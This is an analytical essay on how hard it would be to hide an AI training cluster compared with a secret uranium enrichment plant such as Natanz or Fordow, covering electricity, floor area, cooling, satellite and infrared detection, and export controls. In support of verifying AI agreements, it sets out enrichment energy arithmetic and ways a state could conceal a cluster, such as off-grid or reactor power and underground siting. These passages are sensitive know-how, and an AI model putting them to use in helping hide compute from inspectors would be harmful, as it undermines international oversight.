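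Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW. That is enough power for about 525,000 H100s at 1,800 watts each. It is about 95 times the estimated power demand of Natanz at full design capacity and nearly 1,600 times that of Fordow.

### A bomb's worth of uranium against a training run

Measured by output, the comparison is between the electricity used to enrich enough uranium for one bomb and the electricity used for one training run. The separative-work formula gives the first figure.

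To make 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), with 0.3 per cent left in the tails, a plant needs 218.2 kg of feed and produces 217.2 kg of tails. The value function V, which Wood and colleagues credit to the physicist Paul Dirac, is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. So:

SWU per kg of product = 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193

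For the 27.8 kg of this product in a significant quantity, that gives the earlier figure of about 5,400 SWU. A P-2 that draws 200 watts all year uses 1,752 kWh and performs 5 SWU, or 350 kWh per SWU. The electricity for one bomb's worth is then:

5,400 SWU × 350 kWh = 1.9 million kWh, or 1.9 GWh

For the training run, take 5 × 10^26 operations as an illustrative frontier size. An H100 that gets 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1,800 watts, that is about 2.2 × 10^11 operations per joule. The run therefore needs:

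5 × 10^26 ÷ (2.2 × 10^11) ≈ 2.25 × 10^15 joules, or 625 GWh

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish the training run in about 145 days. On these inputs, the run would use about 330 times as much electricity as enriching enough uranium for one bomb. Enriching enough for twenty bombs would take about a sixteenth of the run's electricity.

The ratio depends on choices that an analyst could reasonably make differently. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

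| Input | Base case | Changed to | Energy of run ÷ energy of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 330 |
| Operations in the run | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 660 |
| | | 3 × 10^25 | 20 |
| | | 10^24 | 0.7 |
| Facility power per H100 | 1,800 W | 1,000 W | 180 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | 30% | 440 |
| Electricity per SWU | 350 kWh | 100 kWh | 1,160 |
| | | 4,000 kWh (IR-1 at 200 W) | 29 |
| Uranium-235 left in tails | 0.3% | 0.5% | 415 |
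| Uranium fed to the plant | Natural | 60% enriched, 20% tails | 30,000 |

The size of the training run matters most among the AI inputs, and an agreement would have to specify it. The proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run at the top of this range takes hundreds of times as much electricity as making a bomb. A run at the bottom takes less electricity than making one bomb, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in about a month. A stricter agreement would thus prohibit more runs, including smaller ones that are harder to detect from their power use.

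The last row overstates the gap because it assumes the uranium is already partly enriched, while the training run starts from scratch. 330 is a fairer figure than 30,000.

With several inputs at the unfavourable end of their ranges, training and enrichment use about the same amount of energy. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations at 1,000 watts per chip uses about 21 GWh, as does producing a significant quantity with IR-1 machines at 200 watts each. But Fordow would use this energy over four years at 600 kW, while 10,000 H100s would use it in about three months at 10 MW. An outside observer would be looking for power draw at the time, and the cluster's would still be about 17 times as high as Fordow's.

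If the owner could wait a year for the run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about 40,000 H100s would be enough and would draw 71 MW instead of 180 MW. Delay may be the drawback a secret project can least accept if its rivals are also training models, and it would give others more time to find the site.

### How the electricity arrives and who could notice

An enrichment plant that draws a few hundred kilowatts can connect to the same kind of local line as a small factory, through one or two transformers. Fordow's transformers were in its utilities building. A plant as large as the full design for Natanz would draw 10 or 20 MW and would probably need its own substation, but many industrial plants that draw that much power would need one too.

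A 180 MW site ordinarily needs a high-voltage transmission line and a substation with several very large transformers, each of which may weigh more than a hundred tonnes. The transformers usually stand in an open yard, where satellites can photograph them, and analysts can use their number and size to estimate a rough upper limit on the site's power draw. A buried cable would remove the overhead line. Teague and colleagues point out that undersea cables routinely carry gigawatt-scale loads, so the technology exists. The cable still has to join the grid somewhere, and grid engineers have to plan for its load. Hiding a steady 180 MW load would therefore mean sharing the secret with people who have no other connection to AI, and the Iranian cases suggest that intelligence services learn most from people and their communications.

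National statistics would be much less useful. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* gives Iran's total generation in 2023 as 385 TWh, an average of about 44,000 MW. A 180 MW cluster running all year would add 1.6 TWh, or 0.4 per cent. The same source puts Iran's consumption at about 332 TWh and its net exports at 0.9 TWh, which leaves some 52 TWh for transmission losses and other accounting differences. The cluster would be about 3 per cent of that remainder. It would be even harder to see in the totals for the United States or China, whose grids are many times larger.

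Records for individual sites would be more useful to analysts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest obtaining them without the other state's consent by stealing data from the grid operator or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for a high load that stays nearly flat day and night. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day.

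Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and continuous industrial processes also have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount because it omits many Chinese facilities. They also report that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. An unexplained flat load of 180 MW would put a site on a list of perhaps a few thousand that analysts could check one by one, but it would not prove that somebody was training a model there.

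A list of sites that draw as much power as a centrifuge plant would be too long to search. Koopmanschap and Barten note that in the United States alone, millions of commercial customers have loads of around 100 kW. The plant's load would also be flat, since operators keep centrifuges spinning and the machines tend to fail when they change speed, but a supermarket full of refrigerators would have a similar load at this size.

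Habib tested whether the centrifuge motors could reveal a plant. Their alternating current produces a weak magnetic field, and in the model a sensitive receiver could detect 1,000 P-2 machines with unshielded motors from one or two kilometres away. An aluminium casing 10 mm thick cut this to about 150 metres at best, and a 50 mm casing to less than 10 metres. North Korea had ordered aluminium tubes 52 mm thick. Ground overhead also weakens the field. In wet soil it falls to about 37 per cent of its strength every 36 metres, so a hall at Fordow's reported depth of 80 to 90 metres would lose about nine-tenths of its signal. Dry soil and concrete block less of it. At these ranges, a search team would already need to know roughly where the plant was. Habib also ran a small motor and looked for its frequency on the power line that fed it. The line became noisier but showed no clear signal at that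 frequency.

This weakness has helped secret centrifuge programmes stay hidden. Kemp said in his lecture that Libya's went undetected for 16 years, China's for about 21 and North Korea's for about 26. These periods count from the start of each programme and include years of laboratory work, so they are not comparable with the much shorter times from groundbreaking to discovery at Natanz and Fordow. Low power use is only one of the reasons he gave, but a large cluster would lack that advantage.

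If analysts could measure a suspected cluster's power consumption, they could roughly estimate its computing capacity, as Wasil and colleagues propose. At 1,800 watts per chip, a load of 180 MW corresponds to 100,000 H100s. But if the site held newer chips that did twice as much work per joule, the same load would correspond to 200,000 H100-equivalents. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. The estimate also fails if the owner divides a training run among several sites, each with a smaller load. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this as one reason to track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

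### Generating power off the grid

A state could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, which is easy for a small centrifuge plant. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a plant that draws 216 kW needs about 1,300 litres a day, or one 30,000-litre tanker lorry every three weeks or so. The 180 MW cluster draws about 800 times as much power. It would need a little over a million litres a day, or 36 lorries every day for the 145 days of the run, and a satellite could photograph that traffic.

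Natural gas is more practical because it comes by pipeline. At 40 per cent efficiency, the turbines would burn about 1.1 million cubic metres a day. A gas pipeline can run underground, and in a country like Iran, which gets 79 per cent of its electricity from gas, another pipeline or gas-fired station would not look unusual. The site would still need exhaust stacks and 180 MW of turbines, and its gas supplier would know how much gas it used.

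Wasil and colleagues also mention a data centre inside a power station, where its consumption would never appear as a load on the public grid. A large station could spare 180 MW. Outsiders could detect the missing output if they could estimate both how much fuel the station burned and how much electricity it delivered, but they might attribute a small shortfall to poor efficiency or idle equipment. The station would be conspicuous, but it would give the owner a reason to have cables and transformers there, much as the rocket base gave Iran a reason to have tunnels at Fordow.

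A more ambitious option is a naval reactor. For decades, navies have generated tens to hundreds of megawatts away from any grid. A submarine's reactor fits inside a hull and runs for years without refuelling, so it seems to remove the need for both a transmission line and fuel lorries.

Naval reactors could physically power the cluster, but their published figures are usually for heat output. Turbines turn only about a quarter to a third of that heat into electricity, so 180 MW of electricity needs roughly 540 to 720 MW of heat. A typical submarine reactor is thought to produce no more than about 200 MW of heat, so the cluster would need three or four. The two reactors on a large American aircraft carrier would together be enough if all their steam went to generators, but on a ship most of it drives the propellers. Russia's floating power station *Akademik Lomonosov* is a closer precedent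 because it is built to make electricity. Its two small reactors, related to those in Russian icebreakers, supply about 70 MW of electricity, so the cluster would need three such stations.

A hidden reactor would also have to shed the heat that doesn't become electricity, which is two to three times as much as the cluster gives off. Ships release this heat into the sea. The state would also have a second suspicious project to hide, because it would need to build or divert reactors, supply enriched fuel and find naval engineers to run them. Wood and colleagues regard centrifuge plants as much easier to hide than reactors, partly because centrifuges use little power and emit little that anyone can detect. A cluster with its own reactor would resemble the type of nuclear site that is harder to hide.

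The reply is strongest for the few states that already build naval reactors, including the United States and China, which are also the most able to assemble a large cluster. These states have nuclear shipyards and fuel, their military reactors are outside civil inspection, and one more reactor order might not attract attention. One small reactor could power a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which needs 18 MW. Supplying 180 MW would be a very large undertaking, but possible. A cluster the size of Colossus 2, at 946 MW, would need about 3,000 MW or more of reactor heat, which is the scale of a full-sized nuclear power station.

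### Better chips and larger sites

Chip designers keep getting more operations out of each joule. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per joule as the H100, the energy for the run of 5 × 10^26 operations falls from 625 to about 310 GWh, and its ratio to the energy for enriching a bomb's worth of uranium falls from 330 to 165. A tenfold gain would reduce the ratio to 33. Better training methods have a similar effect.

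Enrichment has already undergone a similar change. By Habib's figures, switching from gaseous diffusion to good centrifuges cut the electricity per SWU by a factor of 25. Producing one significant quantity at the diffusion rate takes 13.5 GWh, and the training run would use only 46 times as much. The amount of uranium in a bomb did not grow as enrichment became more efficient, so a state with a fixed target could build a smaller plant and spend less on power.

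AI developers have no fixed amount of computing to reach. More efficient chips let them train the same model with less electricity or a larger one with the same electricity, and competition has pushed the leading companies towards larger models. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations to train. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is fifty times as large, so chips would have to become fifty times as efficient for it to use the same energy. The companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so they build for more than one run at a time. The largest sites therefore continue to grow even as the power needed for any particular model falls.

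A hidden cluster would not have to grow as the largest sites do. If an agreement stopped open development at some level, a cheat would need only enough computing to pass that level, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the amount needed for dangerous capabilities to fall as algorithms improve. Analysts who looked only for gigawatt sites could miss such a cluster. Kemp describes a similar mistake in American intelligence on the Soviet Union. Many analysts assumed that the Soviets still enriched uranium by diffusion, as the United States did, and American intelligence officially concluded that they had centrifuges only 34 years after they built their first centrifuge plant.

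## Floor area and cooling

A large cluster needs hundreds of times as much power as a centrifuge plant, but it doesn't need a bigger hall. Fordow's centrifuge hall has room for AI chips that would draw about 130 MW, more than 200 times the highest estimate for its centrifuges. Supplying that much electricity and removing the heat would be harder than finding the space. Both require equipment outside the hall, which satellites can often photograph.

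### The halls at Natanz and Fordow

The two large halls at Natanz have a gross area of about 32,000 square metres each, and the service building beside them covers another 7,700. Albright and Hinderstein allowed about one square metre of floor per centrifuge and so estimated a capacity of 50,000. They said Iran could fit substantially more by packing the machines closer together or stacking them. Iran never came near 50,000. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, put the number of centrifuges underground at just over 18,400 in June 2025. If those were all in one of the two halls, as their account suggests, each machine had about 1.75 square metres.

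Fordow's dimensions come from an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) describes a drawing of a tunnel planned as the centrifuge area. The tunnel is 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, so its floor area is 3,250 square metres, a twentieth of that at Natanz. An early layout shows cascades that measure 2 by 21 metres and hold about 168 machines each, or four per square metre. The rest of the floor is for corridors, pipes and the equipment that feeds in uranium and collects it. Iran eventually planned for 16 cascades of 174 machines, or about 1.2 square metres of tunnel floor per machine. Iran Watch uses a similar figure of one square metre per centrifuge, at which 3,000 centrifuges need about as much space as two ice-hockey rinks.

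The drawings are early plans, and Iran changed some details. Inspectors described two halls, which Albright and colleagues place in this single long tunnel. But the entrances in the drawings line up with those in satellite images, so the area is unlikely to be badly wrong.

Israeli officials also date the archive's drawings to before about 2004, which would lengthen the estimate of how long Iran kept Fordow secret. If they are right, Iran was digging the tunnel for centrifuges from about 2002 and hid the plant from the public for about seven years. The 2006 starting date used earlier gives about three years, and Iran's own date of 2007 gives about two. Israel is an interested party, but the support buildings in one of the archive's pictures match satellite images of the site from 2004.

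The space around the cascades can be a clue to a plant's purpose. When inspectors first visited Fordow in October 2009, workers in one hall were stripping out the pipes and cutting into the rock to make room for larger autoclaves, the ovens that turn solid uranium hexafluoride into gas. A plant that makes weapon-grade uranium from partly enriched feed needs only small autoclaves. Several inspectors therefore suspected that Iran was hurriedly converting a weapons plant into a civilian one, while Iran said it was correcting mistakes. Albright and colleagues find the inspectors' view the most convincing, though they acknowledge some contrary evidence. An inspector could learn much less about purpose from a hall full of AI racks, because the same racks can train a permitted model or a forbidden one.

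Dividing the earlier power estimates by these areas gives 155 watts per square metre for Natanz at full design capacity and between 5 and 185 for Fordow. Wood and colleagues gave 160 for a typical centrifuge plant. Fordow's upper figure is close to Natanz's mainly because both are based on 200 watts and about a square metre of floor per machine.

### Filling Fordow with racks

AI racks use far more power in the same space. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, introduced in 2024, holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kW, and the company's newer racks draw more. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, puts an AI rack at over 100 kW and a rack of ordinary processors at 5 to 15 kW. The Nvidia rack is about 0.6 metres wide, just over a metre deep and 2.2 metres tall. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* gives the height of Iran's basic centrifuge as about 2.1 metres on its base, so a hall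 tall enough for the centrifuge should be nearly tall enough for the rack.

Four rows of racks would fit along Fordow's tunnel. With 1.2 metres of depth for each row, to leave room for pipes and cables, the racks take up 4.8 metres of the 13-metre width. That leaves five aisles of about 1.6 metres. Each row has space for 416 racks, or 1,664 in all. If a third of those positions go to cross-passages, network switches, coolant pumps and electrical panels, about 1,100 racks remain, at roughly 3 square metres each. In the number format used earlier, each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The hall would then hold:

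- Chips: 1,100 × 72 = 79,200
- Computing power: 79,200 × 2.5 ≈ 198,000 H100-equivalents
- Power for the racks: 1,100 × 120 kW = 132 MW
- Power with a fifth more for cooling: about 158 MW

This cluster could finish the training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 73 days. At the same spacing, the two halls at Natanz would hold about 21,500 racks and need about 2,600 MW excluding cooling, well over twice the power of Colossus 2.

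Older equipment takes up more room. A rack with four of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers draws about 41 kW, and 1,100 such racks would hold 35,200 H100s and need about 63 MW with networking and cooling. Even if racks of ordinary processors filled Fordow, they would draw 5.5 to 16.5 MW, at least nine times as much as the centrifuges.

If the owner kept Fordow's electricity supply as it was, power and heat removal would limit the cluster long before floor space did. The highest estimate for the whole plant, including its pumps, lighting and cooling, was 1.2 MW. That would run eight of the dense racks, or about 1,440 H100-equivalents. The racks would occupy 24 square metres, less than 1 per cent of the hall.

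Compared by output, a training cluster needs a smaller hall than a centrifuge plant but far more power. To enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in a year, a plant needs about 1,080 Pakistani P-2 centrifuges, which take up about 1,080 square metres. Iran Watch compares a plant of this size to two and a half basketball courts. A cluster that finishes the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in a year needs 40,000 H100-equivalents, which fit in 222 of the dense racks, or about 670 square metres. The cluster draws about 32 MW and the centrifuges 216 kW, so hall size is the wrong measure for an analyst searching for clusters.

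### Equipment that does not fit in the hall

The rack calculation leaves out most of a data centre. The 158 MW cluster would also need a substation, which might cover a hectare. It would need about 90 chillers if each removed 1.5 MW of heat, and these might take up 5,000 square metres, including space between them for air to circulate. About 50 backup diesel generators of 3 MW each might take up another 5,000 square metres. Together these come to about 20,000 square metres, six times the area of Fordow's hall, though this estimate uses ordinary industrial sizes and a real design could differ a good deal.

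A planned data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates suggests a much larger figure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives its announced capacity as 100 MW, in 20 halls of 5 MW each, on a footprint of 100,000 square metres. At that ratio, 132 MW of racks would need 132,000 square metres, or 40 times the area of Fordow's hall. Khazna, the company building Ajman, had no reason to keep the site compact, so this figure probably reflects what a commercial developer might choose rather than the minimum a cluster requires.

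| | Floor area | Power | Watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, centrifuge hall | 3,250 m² | 15 to 600 kW | 5 to 185 |
| Natanz, both halls at design capacity | 64,600 m² | 10 MW | 155 |
| Ajman, whole footprint | 100,000 m² | 100 MW | 1,000 |
| Fordow's hall filled with dense AI racks | 3,250 m² | 132 MW | About 41,000 |

An owner could do without some of this equipment. After a power cut, a training run can restart from its last saved copy, so a cluster used only for training needs backup generators less than a bank's data centre does. Analysts can't rule out a cluster just because a site has no generators. The substation or power plant and the cooling equipment are harder to omit.

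Fordow has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow*, the tunnels are too small to hold all of a centrifuge plant's supporting operations, so Iran needed a support area on the surface.

### Heat from centrifuges and from chips

Centrifuges need steady temperatures more than they need powerful cooling. Uranium hexafluoride stays a gas at room temperature only at low pressure, and if part of a machine gets too cold, the gas can freeze there and unbalance the rotor. Small temperature differences between the top and bottom of the rotor also drive a slow circulation of gas along its length, which produces much of the separation, so the machines separate less well if the hall's temperature drifts. Elsewhere in the plant, operators warm the feed cylinders to release the gas and chill the product and tails so that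 they freeze inside their containers.

Friction in the centrifuges turns nearly all their electricity into heat, but the amount of heat is small. At 600 kW, the upper estimate for Fordow, about 33 cubic metres of air a second would carry it out while warming by 15 degrees. An ordinary ventilation shaft can handle that flow.

A chip turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. Its transistors convert a little electrical energy into heat each time they switch. The results store almost no energy, and the light that leaves through fibre-optic cables carries away a negligible amount. A cluster that draws 100 MW therefore has to shed about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs.

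The table gives the heat in gigajoules per hour and as the amount of water it could bring from 20 °C to boiling point in an hour.

| | Power | Heat per hour | Water brought to the boil per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow, low estimate | 15 kW | 0.05 GJ | 160 litres |
| Fordow, high estimate | 600 kW | 2.2 GJ | 6,500 litres |
| Natanz at design capacity | 10 MW | 36 GJ | 107,000 litres |
| 10 MW cluster | 10 MW | 36 GJ | 107,000 litres |
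| 100 MW cluster | 100 MW | 360 GJ | 1.1 million litres |

A 10 MW cluster gives off as much heat as Natanz would have with all 50,000 centrifuges running, assuming 200 watts per centrifuge. Natanz would have spread that heat over 64,600 square metres, while about 70 dense racks would produce it in 200 square metres. Iran actually installed roughly 18,400 centrifuges underground, so on the same assumption Natanz's heat output was probably closer to 3.7 MW.

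Air alone could not cool a full hall of AI racks at Fordow. Removing 132 MW with air that warms by 15 degrees takes about 7,300 cubic metres a second. Even at 10 metres a second, a strong wind, that flow would need around 20 tunnels, each six metres high and wide. Water that warms by 10 degrees could remove the same heat at about 3.2 cubic metres a second, which would need one pipe a little over a metre across and a second for the return. Water could therefore carry the heat out of the mountain without much difficulty, but something on the surface would still have to get rid of it.

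The surrounding rock would do little to cool the cluster, because heat spreads only about three metres through rock in 90 days. If Fordow's hall is about six metres high, warming the nearest three metres of rock by 20 degrees would absorb roughly 1.3 million megajoules. The full cluster would produce that much heat in under three hours, while the centrifuges, at 600 kW, would take more than three weeks.

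Some data centres get rid of their heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Each litre carries off about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100 MW cluster cooled only this way would evaporate about 3.6 million litres a day. Fordow's centrifuges would need less than one tanker lorry of water a day. The Modern War Institute reports that some of the larger data centres consume up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, enough to remove roughly 500 MW of heat. In a dry region such as the one around Qom, a supply on this scale would need wells, a canal or a large pipeline, and the local water authority would know about it.

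Wasil and colleagues list putting a data centre underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water as ways to evade remote sensing. Coastal power stations already get rid of heat in this second way. A 100 MW cluster would warm a river that carries 24 cubic metres a second by one degree. But the cluster would have to be beside a large body of water, which Fordow is not, and infrared images can sometimes show the warm water spreading from an outfall.

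### Cooling equipment at Natanz and Fordow

Natanz's halls were underground, but much of its cooling equipment was above ground. Its air conditioning used chillers, machines that produce cold water or coolant to cool a building's air. In their survey of the sites bombed in June 2025, Albright and colleagues counted at least 19 chillers in satellite images taken after Iran had moved them to different parts of the complex. They took the move as a sign that the halls were idle, since a working plant would need its air conditioning. The images also show the plant's main electrical equipment, its backup generators and a damaged pipeline that probably carried steam.

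If the 19 chillers shared the full design load of 10 MW equally, each would remove about 530 kW of heat. Large office buildings and hospitals use machines of that size. The real load was probably smaller, because Iran installed fewer than half of the planned centrifuges. Some of the chillers may have been spares or served other buildings. A 100 MW cluster would need about 190 machines of this size. An analyst who knows what Natanz is can interpret its chillers, but 19 chillers at an unknown site could belong to many kinds of factory.

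Albright and Hinderstein saw other underground structures near the halls in images of the construction work from 2002 and 2003, but could not identify their purpose. They noted that such a plant needs buildings to handle fresh and exhaust air, electricity and water. They also saw that the above-ground buildings for assembling and testing centrifuges had one air-conditioning system for every two buildings.

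At Fordow, a ventilation shaft connects the tunnels to the surface, and Albright and colleagues call the ventilation system critical to the plant's operation. Albright and Faragasso also identify a service structure directly above one end of the centrifuge hall. It was visible only briefly in late 2009, before Iran covered it with earth. Earth can hide a structure that needs little airflow, but it would not work for 90 chillers or a row of cooling towers, which have to stay open to the air.

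Fordow's utilities building, which held transformers and water chillers, was small enough that it could have been part of almost any military base. A cluster in the same tunnel would need cooling equipment that takes up more area than the hall.

### What satellite images have shown at AI sites

Analysts have tested satellite imagery on AI data centres whose locations they already knew. The Federation of American Scientists used it to follow construction at Ajman and to identify equipment at Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which had about 200,000 AI chips.

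Images of the Ajman site were better evidence of progress than Khazna's announcements. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. The company first expected to open the site in the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

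But the early images gave no indication of what Khazna was building, and without the announcement an analyst would have had no reason to think of AI. In May 2024 the images showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, a free image with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of the site and a dark line, which a sharper image a month later showed was the start of a road.

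The equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse tends to arrive late. In the study's sequence of eight construction stages, cooling equipment and substations come seventh, after the roof and outer walls and just before the owner tests the site. Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so this equipment may appear only months before the first training run, which leaves little time for early warning. Foundations are visible much earlier, and the study suggests that analysts might use them to estimate how many rows of racks a building will hold, but it would be much harder to tell from foundations alone that the building was for AI.

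In Memphis, xAI had put its chips in a former appliance factory, and the study identified the main hall largely by the equipment around it. The images showed three substations, gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, rows of backup generators, cooling towers with large fans, and chillers with many small fans. Cooling tower fans are visible in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but seeing the smaller fans on a chiller generally requires pixels under 30 centimetres.

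Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment. For Colossus, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. At 1,500 watts per chip, that range corresponds to 133,000 to 333,000 chips. Analysts have to assume a fan speed because images don't show it, and the estimate also depends on their identifying the equipment correctly. Some of Amazon's data centres may show no clear cooling equipment, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

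The study also used substations to estimate power capacity. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation, and a newer one looked about the same size, so the estimate for the newer one was also about 150 MW. The utility's announcement supported this, although the first substation was supplying 142 MW. This is a good result, but it relied on a published figure. Nobody would publish the capacity of a substation at a secret site, so the analyst would have to estimate it from the equipment alone.

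Overhead images also showed xAI exceeding its limit on gas turbines. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, where the company had permission for 15, according to the Federation's study. After local people complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographers could fly over Memphis because it is in an open country, and they knew what to count. An analyst looking for a secret site in a closed country would have neither advantage, although the study suggests that satellite images could have worked as well as the aerial photographs.

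According to the study, visible-light images are probably not enough to find data centres from scratch, since even a very large building may look too generic. It also notes that substations near a data centre may serve someone else, and that in hot countries such as the Emirates they may be indoors. The study discusses a more sceptical 2024 argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who held that satellites reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Memphis results support part of that argument. The images gave a usable range for power, but no information about the chips beyond what could be calculated from that range.

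The method is also weakest for clusters near the size of an enrichment plant. The study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centres often occupy existing buildings and may have none of the features it describes. A 10 MW cluster, which gives off as much heat as the full design for Natanz, is well below that range.

### Infrared images

Thermal infrared sensors might help, because they measure surface temperature. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding hidden data centres, since the heat from AI chips is hard to mask, but they report no trial at a real site. The Federation's study used only visible and near-infrared images, which record reflected sunlight, not heat, and it left thermal imaging to later work. It mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, whose thermal pixels are as small as 3.5 metres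 across.

An infrared image would not show the hall through the ground. Heat takes roughly two years to spread through the eight metres of earth over Natanz, and about two centuries to pass through 80 metres of rock at Fordow. An analyst would have to look for warm equipment on the surface. That equipment can be hard to spot, because infrared sensors record the temperature of surfaces and barely detect the moving air that carries away most of the heat. A cooling tower that evaporates water may be hardly warmer than its surroundings while it removes tens of megawatts. Warmth alone also would not identify a training cluster, because steelworks, power stations and cement plants are warm too.

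Small clusters are harder to detect in thermal images with large pixels. Free thermal images from the Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across. The 90 chillers of the Fordow-sized cluster would fill about half of one such pixel. If they were 10 degrees warmer than the surrounding ground, the whole pixel would appear about 5 degrees warmer, which an analyst might notice at night. A 10 MW cluster would need only about seven chillers, covering about 220 square metres. They would raise the pixel's average temperature by about 0.2 degrees, less than the usual difference between neighbouring roofs. In a HotSat-2 image, each chiller would cover two or three pixels and might be visible separately, but the analyst would first need a reason to look at that building.

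## Supply chains

Purchases can give analysts a reason to look at a particular building. Iran bought its centrifuge design and first parts abroad, and most states that wanted a large AI cluster would have to import the chips. Iran later learned to make centrifuges itself, so outsiders could learn less from its purchases. No importing state has yet learned to make the most advanced AI chips, although China makes enough chips for several large clusters.

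### How Iran learned to make centrifuges

Iran's first centrifuge was based on a design by Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole Urenco's designs while working there in the 1970s, and Pakistan turned them into the P-1 and P-2 machines. In the mid-1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington, Khan began to build an export network and ordered twice as many components as Pakistan's own programme needed. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they believed he was still buying only for Pakistan. The parts were the same ones Pakistan used, so only the quantity could have shown that some were for export.

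The IAEA reconstructed the sales to Iran in a report of November 2007. The report mentions only a "supply network", which the Arms Control Association identifies as Khan's. In February 1987 the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization told the prime minister that the work should be fully confidential, and the prime minister approved it a week later. Iran says that the network delivered some parts of two disassembled centrifuges that year, with drawings and specifications. Three researchers worked on the project until 1993.

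The Khan network sold Iran more equipment after a second offer in 1993. Libya had originally ordered most of what reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that components for roughly 500 P-1 centrifuges went to Iran. The components were of poor quality, so at a meeting in Dubai in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of the better P-2 centrifuge as compensation.

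Iran still could not build a reliable centrifuge. It told the IAEA that it had trouble making components throughout the 1990s and successfully tested P-1 centrifuges only at the end of the decade, about twelve years after the first drawings arrived. The large plant at Natanz began enriching in 2007, twenty years after the drawings arrived. Much of this chronology comes from Iran, but the IAEA found most of it consistent with its interviews of network members and its own investigation of Iran's purchases.

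Iran made centrifuge components in small workshops, most of which belonged to military industrial organisations. One in Tehran belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran acknowledged that workshop's purpose in February 2003, after the IAEA asked about open-source reports. The IAEA (2004) reports that inspectors took samples at other workshops on military sites in January 2004. From outside, a workshop that makes rotor parts looks much like any other machine shop, so a satellite search for centrifuge factories would be even harder than one for enrichment halls.

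### What export controls delayed

Between 1985 and 2002 Iran acquired about 2,000 components and some sub-assemblies, according to an IAEA count cited by Iran Watch. It also imported dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. These included high-strength aluminium for rotors, maraging steel (a very strong alloy) for the flexible joints between rotor sections, vacuum pumps and computer-controlled machine tools. To get them, Iran used front companies, ordered in the name of universities or commercial firms, and shipped goods through third countries, according to the Washington Institute.

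Export controls worked best on goods that Iran needed in bulk and could not make. In 2002 its Atomic Energy Organization hired a private company to develop a version of the P-2 centrifuge. The company's owner told the IAEA that he could find most materials in Iran but had to look abroad for magnets, bearings and oils. He obtained 150 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled those orders. The first 150 might have passed for research, but the larger quantity was enough for thousands of centrifuges. A supplier could therefore infer that someone was planning an enrichment plant, though not where.

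Finished components became harder to buy after Khan's network collapsed and the UN began imposing sanctions in 2006. In 2011 a UN panel listed the critical items that Iran still could not produce, including carbon fibre, maraging steel, vacuum pumps and frequency converters, which control the speed of the motors. Iran responded by buying goods just below the controlled specifications and by developing its own production. It claimed in 2011 that it could make carbon fibre, but was still looking for high-grade fibre abroad in 2013. Iran Watch concluded in 2021 that the items on the UN list were probably no longer bottlenecks.

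By June 2025 Iran had installed over 20,000 centrifuges at its declared plants, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran International reported that the Institute for Science and International Security put the number closer to 22,000, including about 14,700 advanced models. Export controls slowed this programme and probably kept Iran dependent on poor machines for longer. But it is hard to say how many years of delay they caused, because Iran also struggled for years with drawings and parts it already had.

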